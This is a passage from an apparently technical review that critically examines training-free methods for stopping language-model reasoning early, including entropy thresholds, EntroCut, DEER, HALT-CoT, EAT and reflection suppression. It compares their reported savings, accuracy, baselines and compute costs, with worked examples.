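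Sharma and Chopra recommend 5–10 examples for the first formula, 15–20 for the second and at least 25 for the other two, and say that the threshold then varies by less than 5%. Their own figures make this doubtful. With a standard deviation of 0.094 bits, the mean of ten correct attempts has a standard error of 0.030, or 12% of the threshold, and reducing that to 5% would take about 60 correct attempts. The Bayesian formula also needs the spread of the wrong answers, and a model that gets 86% right produces only three or four wrong answers in 25 attempts.

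### How much the rule saves

The savings on AIME all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30 (36.7% is 11 and 43.3% is 13), so they are probably the share of questions on which the rule stopped, rather than the share of tokens saved. A stopped question still uses its first attempt, so if all four attempts use the same number of tokens, stopping on 36.7% of questions saves 27.5% of the tokens. The share of questions stopped mostly follows from the choice of threshold, because about half of the correct attempts fall below the mean for correct attempts. The savings are also relative to running four attempts, so someone who would have run the model once saves nothing.

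The claim about accuracy is weaker still. Sharma and Chopra score the stopped questions by the answers the model gave after all four attempts, although the rule would return the first answer. If they computed the change in accuracy in the same way, it would always be zero. For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA, they report that the model answered 94% of the stopped questions correctly. In a separate analysis of the first attempt alone, the figure was about 80%, compared with 41% for the questions on which the model would have continued. Their tables also give different savings for Qwen3 on AIME 2024 with the same threshold, 43.3% in one and 24% in another.

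The experiments did not include a random baseline, which would do nearly as well as the entropy rule on AIME. Three extra attempts gained gpt-oss-20b only one problem on AIME 2024, so stopping on 11 problems at random would lose about a third of a problem on average. Qwen3 on GPQA is the informative case, because extra attempts gained about 27 questions and stopping on a random 100 would lose about 14 of them. Scoring the first answers on GPQA would show whether entropy does better than random stopping.

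The rule might also be measuring the length of the response. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that entropy predicted Qwen3-14B's errors on 500 grade-school problems, but did not improve the prediction once response length was known.

### Does the signal require a reasoning model?

Sharma and Chopra argue that entropy separates right from wrong answers only in models with advanced reinforcement learning, and they contrast these models with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On GPQA, Llama's correct answers averaged 0.242 bits of entropy and its incorrect ones 0.255, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations that was not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.23).

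This is weak evidence for their claim. Llama answered 55 of the 198 questions correctly, or 28%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Accenture's *llama 3.3 70b instruct*, a documentation page for the same model, lists 50.5% on this benchmark, so something in the setup probably went wrong. If most of the correct answers were lucky guesses, entropy could not separate them from the wrong ones, no matter how Meta trained the model. The sample is also small, so the result is compatible with a gap of up to about 0.5 standard deviations, though not with the 0.73 that gpt-oss-20b showed.

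The division between the models is also wrong. According to Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, the tuned model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 runs only in non-thinking mode, yet it showed the largest gap of the three on AIME 2024. Ding and colleagues found a clear gap in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an even older model. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may strengthen the signal, but a single Llama run can't show that the signal is absent without it.

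### EntroCut

Yan, Liu and Wang (2026), in *EntroCut*, check much earlier and more often. They noticed that in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the entropy of correct and incorrect responses diverged within the first few tokens after the end-of-thinking marker. EntroCut uses this as follows:

1. The model reasons until it writes a reflection word such as "Wait".
2. The software appends the end-of-thinking marker and a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and the model generates $k$ more tokens.
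3. If the average entropy of those $k$ tokens is at or below $\tau$, the thinking phase ends. Otherwise the software discards the probe and the model carries on reasoning.
4. After a stop, the model writes its answer phase freely and can keep working on the problem there.

EntroCut is thus halfway to a trial answer, since it measures the entropy of text that the model would not otherwise have written. The extra text is short, at 50 to 124 tokens per problem. These are the results for two DeepSeek models, from 16 runs per problem (4 on MATH-500):

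| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 → 28.8% | 15,591 → 8,295 | 55.8 → 51.7% | 12,775 → 9,663 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.4 → 23.8% | 15,099 → 7,912 | 42.3 → 38.1% | 14,319 → 9,555 |
| MATH-500 | 83.1 → 81.6% | 4,984 → 3,341 | 92.1 → 91.1% | 4,097 → 3,046 |
| AMC 2023 | 73.0 → 72.8% | 8,834 → 6,000 | 90.3 → 89.2% | 6,434 → 5,216 |

The smaller model saves a third to a half with little loss of accuracy. The larger one saves 24–33% but loses about four points on AIME.

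Yan and colleagues combine the two columns into a trade-off score, the efficiency-performance ratio (EPR). It compares a method with full reasoning and with NoWait, a cruder method that bans reflection words and so marks the cheap, inaccurate end of the scale:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{(\text{Tok}_{\text{full}}-\text{Tok}_{\text{method}})\,/\,(\text{Tok}_{\text{full}}-\text{Tok}_{\text{NoWait}})}{(\text{Acc}_{\text{full}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{method}})\,/\,(\text{Acc}_{\text{full}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{NoWait}})}$$

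For the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, EntroCut saves 7,296 tokens and NoWait saves 7,395, a ratio of 0.99. EntroCut loses 0.4 points of accuracy and NoWait loses 7.1, a ratio of 0.056. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an EPR of 17.5. The 0.4 points are about two answers out of 480, so two more wrong answers would halve the EPR and two fewer would make it infinite. This model's average EPR of 12.4 comes mostly from two benchmarks on which EntroCut lost 0.4 points or less.

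On AIME 2025, Yan and colleagues compared EntroCut with a version that replaced the entropy check with a fixed thinking length. The 7B model scored 38.1% with EntroCut, using 9,555 tokens, and 37.0% with the fixed length, using 9,537. Full reasoning scored 42.3%, so checking entropy recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that the fixed cut lost. The 1.5B model gained more from EntroCut, scoring 23.8% against 21.9% with 7% fewer tokens. Checking entropy helps somewhat, but for the 7B model most of the saving comes from shorter reasoning.

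When Yan and colleagues forced the 7B model to answer immediately after each stop, its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. Much of the reasoning that EntroCut removes from the thinking phase evidently has to happen in the answer phase instead.

### Deciding line by line whether to reason

Entropy can also be used to decide whether a model should start reasoning at all. In *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for programming with a method called UnCert-CoT. Before each new line of code, it computes the entropy of the first token after the indentation and divides it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size to scale it between 0 and 1. They chose this token because it determines the structure of the line.

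If the entropy score is at or below the threshold, the model writes the line directly. If it is above, the model samples five versions, each with a short piece of reasoning followed by the line, and the method keeps the one with the largest average gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens. The entropy version helped at thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 0.2 corresponds to about 2.1 nats, the entropy of a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so the model reasons only when it is very undecided. At thresholds below 0.1, where the model reasons before most lines, it did worse than with no reasoning.

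DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 48.1% of HumanEval's 164 problems when it wrote code directly, 40.8% when it always reasoned first and 55.5% with the entropy rule. On MHPP, a harder set of 210 problems, it solved 26.2% with the rule and 24.7% when writing directly. Zhu and colleagues call this a 6.1% improvement, but the difference is three problems. With a single line of reasoning instead of five samples, the score on MHPP fell to 22.9%, below direct writing, so the gain there depends on the sampling. Zhu and colleagues report no token counts, and all three models they tested are base models without reasoning training.

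They also lack a random baseline. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) includes one, in a simpler setting where the model reasons only if it has low confidence in its direct answer. Four training-free confidence measures did better than reasoning on randomly chosen questions, but which of them worked well varied with the model and dataset.

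### Stopping when entropy rises

Guan and colleagues stop the model when entropy is high, on the theory that a burst of "wait" and "but" means it is stuck. At the ends of reasoning segments, they divide the mean entropy of the last 512 tokens by the mean of the whole trace so far, and insert the end-of-thinking marker if the ratio exceeds 2. For example, a trace that has averaged 0.2 nats stops when its last 512 tokens average more than 0.4. The rule needs no labelled examples or extra tokens, and dividing by the trace's own average adjusts for models with different baselines.

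Across eight models, average accuracy rose by 3.9 points, but length fell by only 1–8%. The rule helps correct failing traces but saves little compute. It is compatible with stopping at low entropy, because a model may need to stop either when it has finished or when it is stuck.

One of their ablations raises doubts about where the gain comes from. On a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they replaced the trace average with 1, so that the rule fires only when the average entropy of the last 512 tokens exceeds the cut-off. That should almost never happen with a cut-off of 2 nats, since Sharma and Chopra's response averages were all below 0.75 nats. Yet accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 67.6% with no rule and 75.5% with the full rule. Unless Guan and colleagues changed the cut-off for this test, most of the improvement comes from something other than the rule firing.

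### A worked example

Suppose a model has to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. The correct answer is 400. When each reasoning step ends, a stopping rule averages the entropies of its tokens, and it stops the reasoning the first time the average is 0.20 nats or less, a threshold invented for this example.

| Step | Content | Tokens | Mean entropy (nats) |
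|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to count each set and correct for overlap | 60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Counts 333 multiples of 3 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Counts 199 multiples of 5 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Works out that the overlap must come off twice | 90 | 0.58 |
| 5 | Counts 66 multiples of 15 | 40 | 0.29 |
| 6 | Computes 333 + 199 − 132 = 400 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Writes "Wait" and rechecks on a smaller range | 200 | 0.55 |
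| 8 | Restates 400 | 40 | 0.09 |

The rule stops after step 6, when the model has the answer, and saves 240 of 560 tokens. At that point the average entropy over the whole trace is 0.40 nats, so a rule based on sequence-level entropy would need a different cut-off.

The model might mistake this for the more familiar problem of counting numbers divisible by 3 or 5, and plan to subtract the overlap once. Because that plan is familiar, step 1 averages 0.15 nats, so the rule stops the reasoning immediately and the model answers 466. It never reaches step 4, where it might have caught the mistake.

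Low entropy shows that the next words are predictable, but they can still be wrong. In *The Alignment Tax*, a wrong answer had higher mean entropy than a correct one about 71% of the time on grade-school mathematics, but only 52% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited ten stopping methods. On two factual benchmarks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 45.9% with one of them, EntroCut, compared with 56.9% with full reasoning and 52.4% with no reasoning.

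**A threshold from another model.** If a second model wrote the same trace with entropies 40% lower, step 2 would average just under 0.20, and the rule would stop the reasoning after only one of the three counts. If its entropies were twice as high, the rule would not stop the reasoning until step 8 and would save nothing.

Entropy thresholds vary widely between models. On AIME 2024, Sharma and Chopra's mean-entropy threshold is 0.244 bits for Qwen3 and 0.720 for gpt-oss-20b. If entropies are roughly normal, the gpt-oss threshold would accept about 99% of Qwen3's wrong answers, and Qwen3's threshold would stop gpt-oss less than 1% of the time. Thresholds also vary by benchmark, and Qwen3's GPQA threshold of 0.403 would accept about a third of its wrong answers on AIME. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that each pair of model and benchmark needs its own calibration. Yan and colleagues also adjusted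 their cut-off for AMC 2023, raising it from 0.15 to 0.2 for the smaller model and lowering it from 0.225 to 0.15 for the larger one. Calibrating by benchmark is hard for a deployed model, because its questions don't arrive sorted into benchmarks.

Nguyen and colleagues ran EntroCut without this tuning, using a single cut-off of 0.20 nats on five models. Accuracy on mathematics and science fell by between 3.0 points (Gemma 4 E4B) and 10.2 points (Qwen3.5-4B), and accuracy on programming problems fell by up to 14.5 points. Their setup may be somewhat unfair to EntroCut, because EntroCut relies on reasoning in the answer phase, which they limited to 2,048 tokens.

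**Routine arithmetic.** In step 2, the model might write out the division digit by digit, text so predictable that its entropy averages 0.12 nats. The rule would stop with 333, before the model had counted the multiples of 5 or 15. Averaging over a full attempt, as Sharma and Chopra do, smooths out such dips, but the rule can then no longer stop partway through an attempt.

A steady decline in entropy is not clearly a sign of progress either. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that token entropy fell at similar rates in two Qwen models' correct and incorrect solutions to AIME 2024 problems. *ERR+* found a sharper fall in correct solutions, but it studied reasoning models, which the two Qwen models are not.

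*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises per-step thresholds in general because a brief dip in entropy is enough to trigger them. One fix is to require two low-entropy steps in a row. In the trace above, that rule would not be triggered by the arithmetic in step 2, but it would also never stop the model, because the model rechecks its work between steps 6 and 8.

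## Control rules that ask for a trial answer

Routine arithmetic has low token entropy whether or not the model is near an answer, so rules that measure entropy in the text so far can stop the reasoning too soon. A second family of training-free methods pauses the reasoning, makes the model begin an answer, and measures how uncertain the model is about that answer. These methods then either end the thinking phase or discard the trial answer and let the reasoning continue.

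In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) told Qwen3-32B that the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asked for Allen's age in ten years. The correct answer is 109, and the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. When forced to answer early, it gave 99 (Allen's age now) after 0 and 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 after 512, 768 and 1,024. The second half of the trace didn't change the answer, but a rule that stopped at the first two matching trial answers would have stopped at 128 tokens with the wrong one.

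### DEER and the probability of a trial answer

Researchers most often compare new methods with DEER (Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning), from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. It uses probabilities and no entropy:

1. The model reasons until it writes a transition word such as "Wait".
2. The software replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
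3. The software takes the highest probability at each token of the trial answer and averages these into a confidence score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software adds the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its answer phase. Otherwise the software goes back to the transition word and the model carries on reasoning.

The score is an arithmetic mean in the first version of the method, though other papers often describe it as a geometric mean. According to the *DEER* code page (2025), Yang and colleagues switched to the geometric mean for Qwen3 models, which tended to be overconfident. They also added the condition that these models write the end-of-thinking marker themselves after the trial answer.

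The geometric mean is somewhat stricter than the arithmetic mean. Suppose a trial answer has ten tokens, nine of them certain and one with a probability of 0.55. The arithmetic mean is 0.955, above the code's threshold of 0.95, but the geometric mean is 0.942, below it. With 19 certain tokens instead of nine, both means pass. Both become less sensitive to a single uncertain token as the answer gets longer, even if the answer's correctness depends on that token.

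The geometric mean is closely related to entropy, since its logarithm is minus the average surprisal of the answer's tokens. But entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the top token has probability 0.95, the entropy is 0.20 nats when one other token has the remaining 0.05 and 0.54 nats when a thousand tokens share it equally. DEER gives both cases the same score.

In the version published in 2026, Yang and colleagues report that DEER shortened reasoning by 19.1–80.1% on 11 models and raised accuracy by 0.3–5.0 points. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) casts doubt on how much the confidence score contributes on Qwen3. On MATH-500, it compared a version that uses only the score with one that checks only whether the model writes the end-of-thinking marker after its trial answer. The marker-only version was more accurate and needs no probabilities.

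### Entropy over candidate answers

The most direct way to use entropy is to compute it over possible answers. *HALT-CoT* (Laaouach, 2025) does this after every reasoning step. It scores each answer in a list of candidates using the model's next-token probabilities, rescales the scores to sum to 1 and computes their entropy. If the entropy is below a threshold, the model stops and returns the most likely candidate. On three benchmarks, five models, including GPT-4, wrote 15–30% fewer tokens, with accuracy within 0.4 points of full reasoning.

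Laaouach's code page lists suggested thresholds of 0.5–0.7 bits for numerical problems, 0.7 for multiple choice and 0.8 for yes/no questions. These thresholds are loose. On a yes/no question, 0.8 bits lets the model stop when it gives one answer a probability of about 76%. Sharma and Chopra object that the method needs a separate threshold for each dataset, which the list seems to confirm.

Rescaling also discards the probability that the model will answer at all. Suppose the model is about to continue reasoning with "So", and gives only 0.9% to option A and 0.1% to option B. The rescaled probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the rule stops the reasoning. Adding a prompt such as "The answer is" would reduce this problem. For numerical questions, someone has to supply the list of candidate answers, and the correct answer may not be on it.

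Adaptive Think, a rule from *Think or Not?* (Yong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), avoids the fixed list. At each paragraph break, it closes the thinking phase, adds a prompt for the answer and estimates a probability for each candidate. For multiple choice, these are the next-token probabilities of the option letters. For mathematics, a tree search up to ten tokens deep finds the five most probable complete answers and multiplies the token probabilities along each path.

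The rule in *Think or Not?* uses the entropy of a distribution over answers, not the entropy of the reasoning text. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes this entropy as an average over the tokens of one trial answer, but that doesn't match the original paper's method section or appendix.

The stopping condition for $l$ candidates with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_l$ is

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{k=1}^{l} -p_k\log_2 p_k \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{e\ln 2}$$

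The right-hand side is a fraction $\alpha$ of 0.53 bits, the largest value that a single term $-p\log_2 p$ can take. Dividing by $l$ makes the rule looser when there are more options. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the total entropy must be at most 0.11 bits for two options and 0.53 bits for ten. If one other option holds all the remaining probability, the top answer needs a probability of about 98.6% with two options and 88% with ten.

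For mathematics, the five probabilities also have to be rescaled. Otherwise, a model that gave only 0.5% to each of its five best answers would average 0.038 bits, below the threshold of 0.053, and the rule would stop the model while it was still very unsure of the answer.

On QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the method cut tokens by 50.8% across six benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.1%. On AIME 2025, average length fell from 14,596 tokens to 4,634, and accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.3%, which is one more correct answer in 150. The results depend on $\alpha$. On MMLU-Pro, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 81.1% with full reasoning, 79.4% with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 74.6% with $\alpha = 0.3$. Yong and colleagues did not compare their rule with cutting every trace at a fixed length, so it's unclear how much of the saving depends on entropy.

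### EAT: the entropy of one token

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, simplify the probe further. The name stands for Entropy After Think, and the method measures the entropy of the single token that would follow the end-of-thinking marker. For a question $Q$ and the paragraphs $r_1,\dots,r_n$ that the model has written so far, this is

$$\text{EAT}_n = H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, r_1, \dots, r_n, \text{marker})\big)$$

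The software computes this at every paragraph break, then removes the marker. The justification is information gain, the entropy of the answer before reasoning minus the entropy after it. The entropy before reasoning is the same throughout the trace, so the software only has to measure the entropy after it.

The rule stops the model when this entropy settles down, whatever its level. It keeps a running mean $M$ and a running variance $V$, both starting at zero:

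$$M_n = (1-\alpha)M_{n-1} + \alpha\,\text{EAT}_n$$

$$V_n = (1-\alpha)V_{n-1} + \alpha\,(\text{EAT}_n - M_n)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly old values lose weight, and 0.2 corresponds to a window of about five paragraphs. Dividing $V_n$ by $1-(1-\alpha)^n$ corrects for $V_n$ starting at zero. When the corrected variance falls below a threshold $\delta$, the software inserts the marker permanently and the model writes its answer.

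Using the variance makes the rule slow to react. If the entropy fluctuates around 1 nat, then drops to zero and stays there, the variance takes roughly 30 more paragraphs to fall below 0.001 when $\alpha = 0.2$. A larger $\delta$ shortens the wait but makes the rule more likely to stop the model when the entropy is only briefly steady. The rule can also stop a model that is still undecided, if its entropy is steady. A model that is evenly split between two options from the first paragraph has a constant entropy of 0.69 nats, and with the same settings the rule stops it after 27 paragraphs, once the running mean has caught up.

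To find out when reasoning stops helping, Wang and colleagues interrupted traces after each paragraph and had the model sample 128 answers. Pass@1 is the share of those answers that were correct. It often levelled off early, sometimes within the first 10–20% of the token budget, and the remaining reasoning made no difference. This is better evidence of overthinking than a single trial answer, which might be correct by luck. Collecting the traces and answers took over 20,000 GPU hours.

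EAT typically started high, fell, and flattened at about the same point as Pass@1. Entropy at ordinary paragraph breaks, without the marker, was noisier and followed Pass@1 less clearly. Wang and colleagues illustrate both patterns with individual questions but don't give a correlation across a benchmark. They also say they can't explain why confident answers tend to be correct.

**Savings.** They compared EAT with giving every question the same token limit, a more demanding baseline than full reasoning. At equal accuracy, EAT used 12–22% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. The savings were larger for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen3 than for DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B, which wrote less to begin with. These results come from a simulation that cut one stored trace per question at different points.

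On GPQA Diamond, EAT saved tokens only after Wang and colleagues removed the questions with a final Pass@1 of 0.8 or lower, which the model did not reliably solve. Nobody running a deployed model could apply that filter. On the full benchmark, EAT did no better than the fixed limit. The entropy kept fluctuating on questions that the model couldn't solve, so the rule used the whole token budget on them. On other questions, Pass@1 started high and declined, and EAT stopped too late or not at all. Wang and colleagues suggest a separate rule for giving up when progress stalls.

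EAT needs token probabilities, but a different model can supply them, so the method can also monitor closed models. Wang and colleagues passed each new piece of a trace to a small open model and measured that model's entropy after the marker. Monitoring Llama 70B with a 1.5-billion-parameter model saved tokens compared with the fixed limit.

They also tried it on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the first eight AIME 2025 questions, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to run the checks. Claude sent its reasoning in small blocks, and the Qwen model ran a check every 20 blocks, or about 100 tokens. Each check finished before the next 100 tokens arrived, so it added no delay. The rule stopped Claude early on all but one of the questions it could solve, and saved at least a minute on each. Checking the accuracy of early answers cost $20–30 per question, which limited the experiment to eight.

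The method measures whether the small model can read a settled answer from the text. That may be good enough near the end of a trace, when the answer is usually written out, but it could still miss the larger model's own uncertainty. The method also requires the full reasoning text, so it can't be used when a provider returns only a summary. Claude 3.7 provided the full text, and Wang and colleagues could find no other closed model that did.

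### Blocking "wait" when the model is sure

If a rule stops the model at the wrong moment, the model loses the rest of its reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the trial answer for a milder intervention. When the model seems sure of its trial answer, the method makes it less likely to write words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and the model ends the thinking phase by itself.

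At each paragraph break, the software requests a trial answer on a separate branch and computes a certainty score

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{mean token entropy of the trial answer}}{\log|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. It then converts the score into a probability of suppression, $p = \max\big(0, \frac{C-\delta}{1-\delta}\big)$, with $\delta = 0.9$. Until the next paragraph break, the software blocks the listed words at each token with probability $p$.

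Dividing the mean entropy by $\log|V|$ overstates the model's certainty. With about 152,000 tokens, as in Qwen's vocabulary, $\log|V|$ is 11.9 nats, so the certainty score $C$ exceeds 0.9 whenever the mean entropy is below 1.19 nats. The paper's worked example treats a score of 0.926 as high certainty, but that score corresponds to 0.88 nats per token, the entropy of a choice between roughly two and a half equally likely tokens. The suppression probability at that score is only 26%, which limits the effect of the overstatement.

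This table gives their averages over four benchmarks, as accuracy and reduction in length:

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 68.0%, −43.0% | 72.5%, −38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 68.2%, −41.6% | 75.9%, −29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 74.4%, −38.8% | 80.8%, −25.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.8% | 64.7%, −20.9% | 65.2%, −41.9% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 61.7% | 61.8%, −18.4% | 64.7%, −18.5% |
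| QwQ-32B | 80.2% | 79.7%, −13.3% | 80.8%, −30.5% |

(For DEER on the Llama model, the printed averages of 56.4% and 35.7% don't match the scores on the individual benchmarks, so the table gives the averages of those scores.)

On Qwen3, suppression loses less accuracy than DEER but saves fewer tokens. The comparison may be unfair to DEER, because Huang, Lin and colleagues do not mention the changes that DEER's developers made for Qwen3. The QwQ result is easier to interpret because QwQ often keeps reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker. Inserting the marker therefore saves few tokens, while blocking words works both before and after it.

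They also include something close to a random baseline, which is rare among these methods. On AMC 2023, they compared suppression guided by certainty with suppression at a fixed probability. The model was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter one:

| Suppression probability | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 0.25 | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 0.5 | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| 1 | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Guided by certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

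At similar lengths, the guided version is 7 to 8 points more accurate. With 40 problems and three runs each, the difference is eight to ten correct answers out of 120, from one model on one benchmark. This is still fairly good evidence that the entropy of a trial answer helps decide *when* to suppress reflection.

### Why the first token can mislead

Consider the earlier counting problem, where the correct answer is 400 and a common mistake gives 466. Suppose the model is evenly split between the two. Its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, and the prompt ends with an opening bracket. A trial answer then has four tokens, which are the three digits and the closing bracket, and only the second digit is uncertain. The methods read this state very differently:

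| Method | What it measures | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAT, with an answer prompt | Entropy of the first token | 0 nats | Stops, once this has lasted |
| Adaptive Think, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Average over five candidate answers | 0.20 bits | Continues (threshold 0.053) |
| DEER, arithmetic mean | Mean top probability | 0.875 | Continues (threshold 0.95) |
| DEER, geometric mean | Same, geometric | 0.84 | Continues |
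| Suppression | Mean entropy of four tokens | 0.17 nats | Blocks "wait" 85% of the time |

EAT fails here because both answers begin with 4. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues write the entropy of an answer with tokens $T_1,\dots,T_N$ as a sum:

$$H(T_1,\dots,T_N) = H(T_1) + \mathbb{E}\big[H(T_2 \mid T_1)\big] + \dots$$

EAT is the first term, and no term can be negative, so EAT must be near zero when the model has settled on one exact answer text. But EAT can also be near zero while the answer is undecided. Averaging over the whole trial answer includes the uncertain digit, but the three certain tokens lower the average. Only the entropy over complete answers gives the full 0.69 nats.

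A shared first digit can also cause the opposite error. If a rule scores each candidate in a list by its first token alone, 400 and 466 always get equal scores, and the entropy can't fall below 1 bit even after the model has decided on one of them.

Formatting is a more common problem. After the marker, a model may begin with a heading, a bold mark or a summary of its reasoning. If it always begins with the same mark, the entropy stays low throughout the reasoning, but if "The" and "To" are about equally likely as the first word, the entropy is high even when the answer is certain. Wang and colleagues found that EAT tracked Pass@1 in the older DeepSeek models only when they added "The final answer:" after the marker. In DeepSeek's May 2025 model and a later Qwen3 model, EAT tracked Pass@1 without the phrase, though adding it improved the results slightly.

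The first token is most informative in multiple choice, where one letter is the whole answer, and least informative for code, since almost any program can begin with the same few words. Wang and colleagues therefore expect EAT to work poorly for code. They also tested EAT on single tool calls, adding an opening bracket after the marker, but the model usually had the right call almost immediately, and most errors were in formatting.

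The marker may not produce an answer. When Yong and colleagues told QwQ-32B to skip the thinking phase on AIME 2025, it still wrote 13,291 tokens per problem, compared with 14,596 normally. On such a model, the first token after the marker may be the start of more reasoning.

### What a probe costs

Each EAT check runs the network once, which takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. An answer prompt adds almost nothing because the model can process all its tokens at once. Wang and colleagues measured less than 0.1 seconds per check with 8,000 tokens of context. On a 10,000-token trace, checking every 100 tokens adds about 1% to the computation. Generating a five-token trial answer at each check adds 5%. Adaptive Think explores several answers, so it could add up to 20% for a four-token answer.

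On MATH-500, EAT did about as well as a DEER-style score computed from five tokens, so it is the better choice for saving computation, at least for short answers. Wang and colleagues also tried stopping when several randomly sampled answers agreed. This needed at least 16 answers per check to work well, and generating even one full answer took over 50 times as long as computing EAT.

DEER can write its trial answers in parallel with the reasoning, which avoids the delay, but the trial answers still take computation. It checks only at transition words, so it makes fewer checks but cannot stop between them.

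These figures assume that the software keeps the network's intermediate results for the trace (the cache) and can branch from them. A service without this ability has to resend the whole trace for each probe and each resumption. In the example with Darrell and Allen, a rule that checks at every interval and stops after 768 tokens generates 768 tokens of reasoning and 28 of trial answers. Full reasoning takes 1,065 tokens with its answer, so the rule saves 269. Without a reusable cache, the six probes and five resumptions also resend 3,328 tokens of reasoning. If an input token costs a tenth as much as an output token, this adds the cost of 333 output tokens, which is more than the rule saves.

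Dong and colleagues tested whether asking for trial answers beats cutting off reasoning at a single fixed length. They trained a small classifier on features of the trial answers. They counted a question as lost if full reasoning got it right and stopping early got it wrong, and they required both methods to lose no more than a set share of all questions. Over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed cut saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the classifier 22.7%. With the limit on lost questions set at 5%, the classifier saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed cut on free-form mathematics with Qwen3, but less on average on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro.

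*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* finds that entropy over answers tends to drop suddenly rather than decline steadily, so control rules might work better if they detected that drop instead of using a fixed threshold.

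## Why single thresholds stop too soon, and tests that accumulate evidence

A rule with a single threshold stops the first time its measurement crosses that threshold, so one misleading trial answer is enough to end the reasoning. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) tested two stopping rules on finished traces from five models on five benchmarks. They forced a trial answer after every reasoning step and found the first point at which each rule would have stopped. The confidence rule uses the geometric-mean version of DEER's score, with a threshold of 0.95. The consistency rule stops after three identical trial answers in a row. Averaged over the 25 model-benchmark pairs, the trial answer at the stopping point was wrong 44% of the time under the confidence rule and 64% under the consistency rule.

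These rates overstate the damage, because on hard questions the model is often wrong in the end anyway. The table compares the share of wrong answers after full reasoning with the share at the first stop, for the weakest and the strongest of the five models:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek 7B, full | Confidence | Consistency | Qwen3-30B, full | Confidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 10.0% | 31.9% | 36.5% | 5.6% | 26.3% | 31.1% |
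| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.9% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 51.9% | 67.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.0% | 38.4% | 67.2% | 27.3% | 36.5% | 55.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.4% | 59.3% | 67.9% | 25.0% | 48.4% | 64.0% |

The figures for early stops cover only questions where the rule stopped the model, so the comparison is approximate. On AIME 2024, the DeepSeek model was wrong half the time whether or not it stopped early. Qwen3-30B was more accurate without early stopping, and the confidence rule roughly tripled its error rate on AIME 2025.

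Min and colleagues also checked what the model would have done if it had continued. It would have corrected 42% of the wrong answers at confidence stops and 55% of those at consistency stops. Multiplying these by the failure rates shows that roughly 19% of all confidence stops and 35% of all consistency stops gave a wrong answer that the model would have corrected. They tried five confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97, and runs of one to eight identical answers, but found no rule that was both safe and useful on the two benchmarks they tested.

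Li, He and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*. On four sets of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was 44% accurate when it stopped based on the confidence of a single step and 55% accurate with full reasoning.

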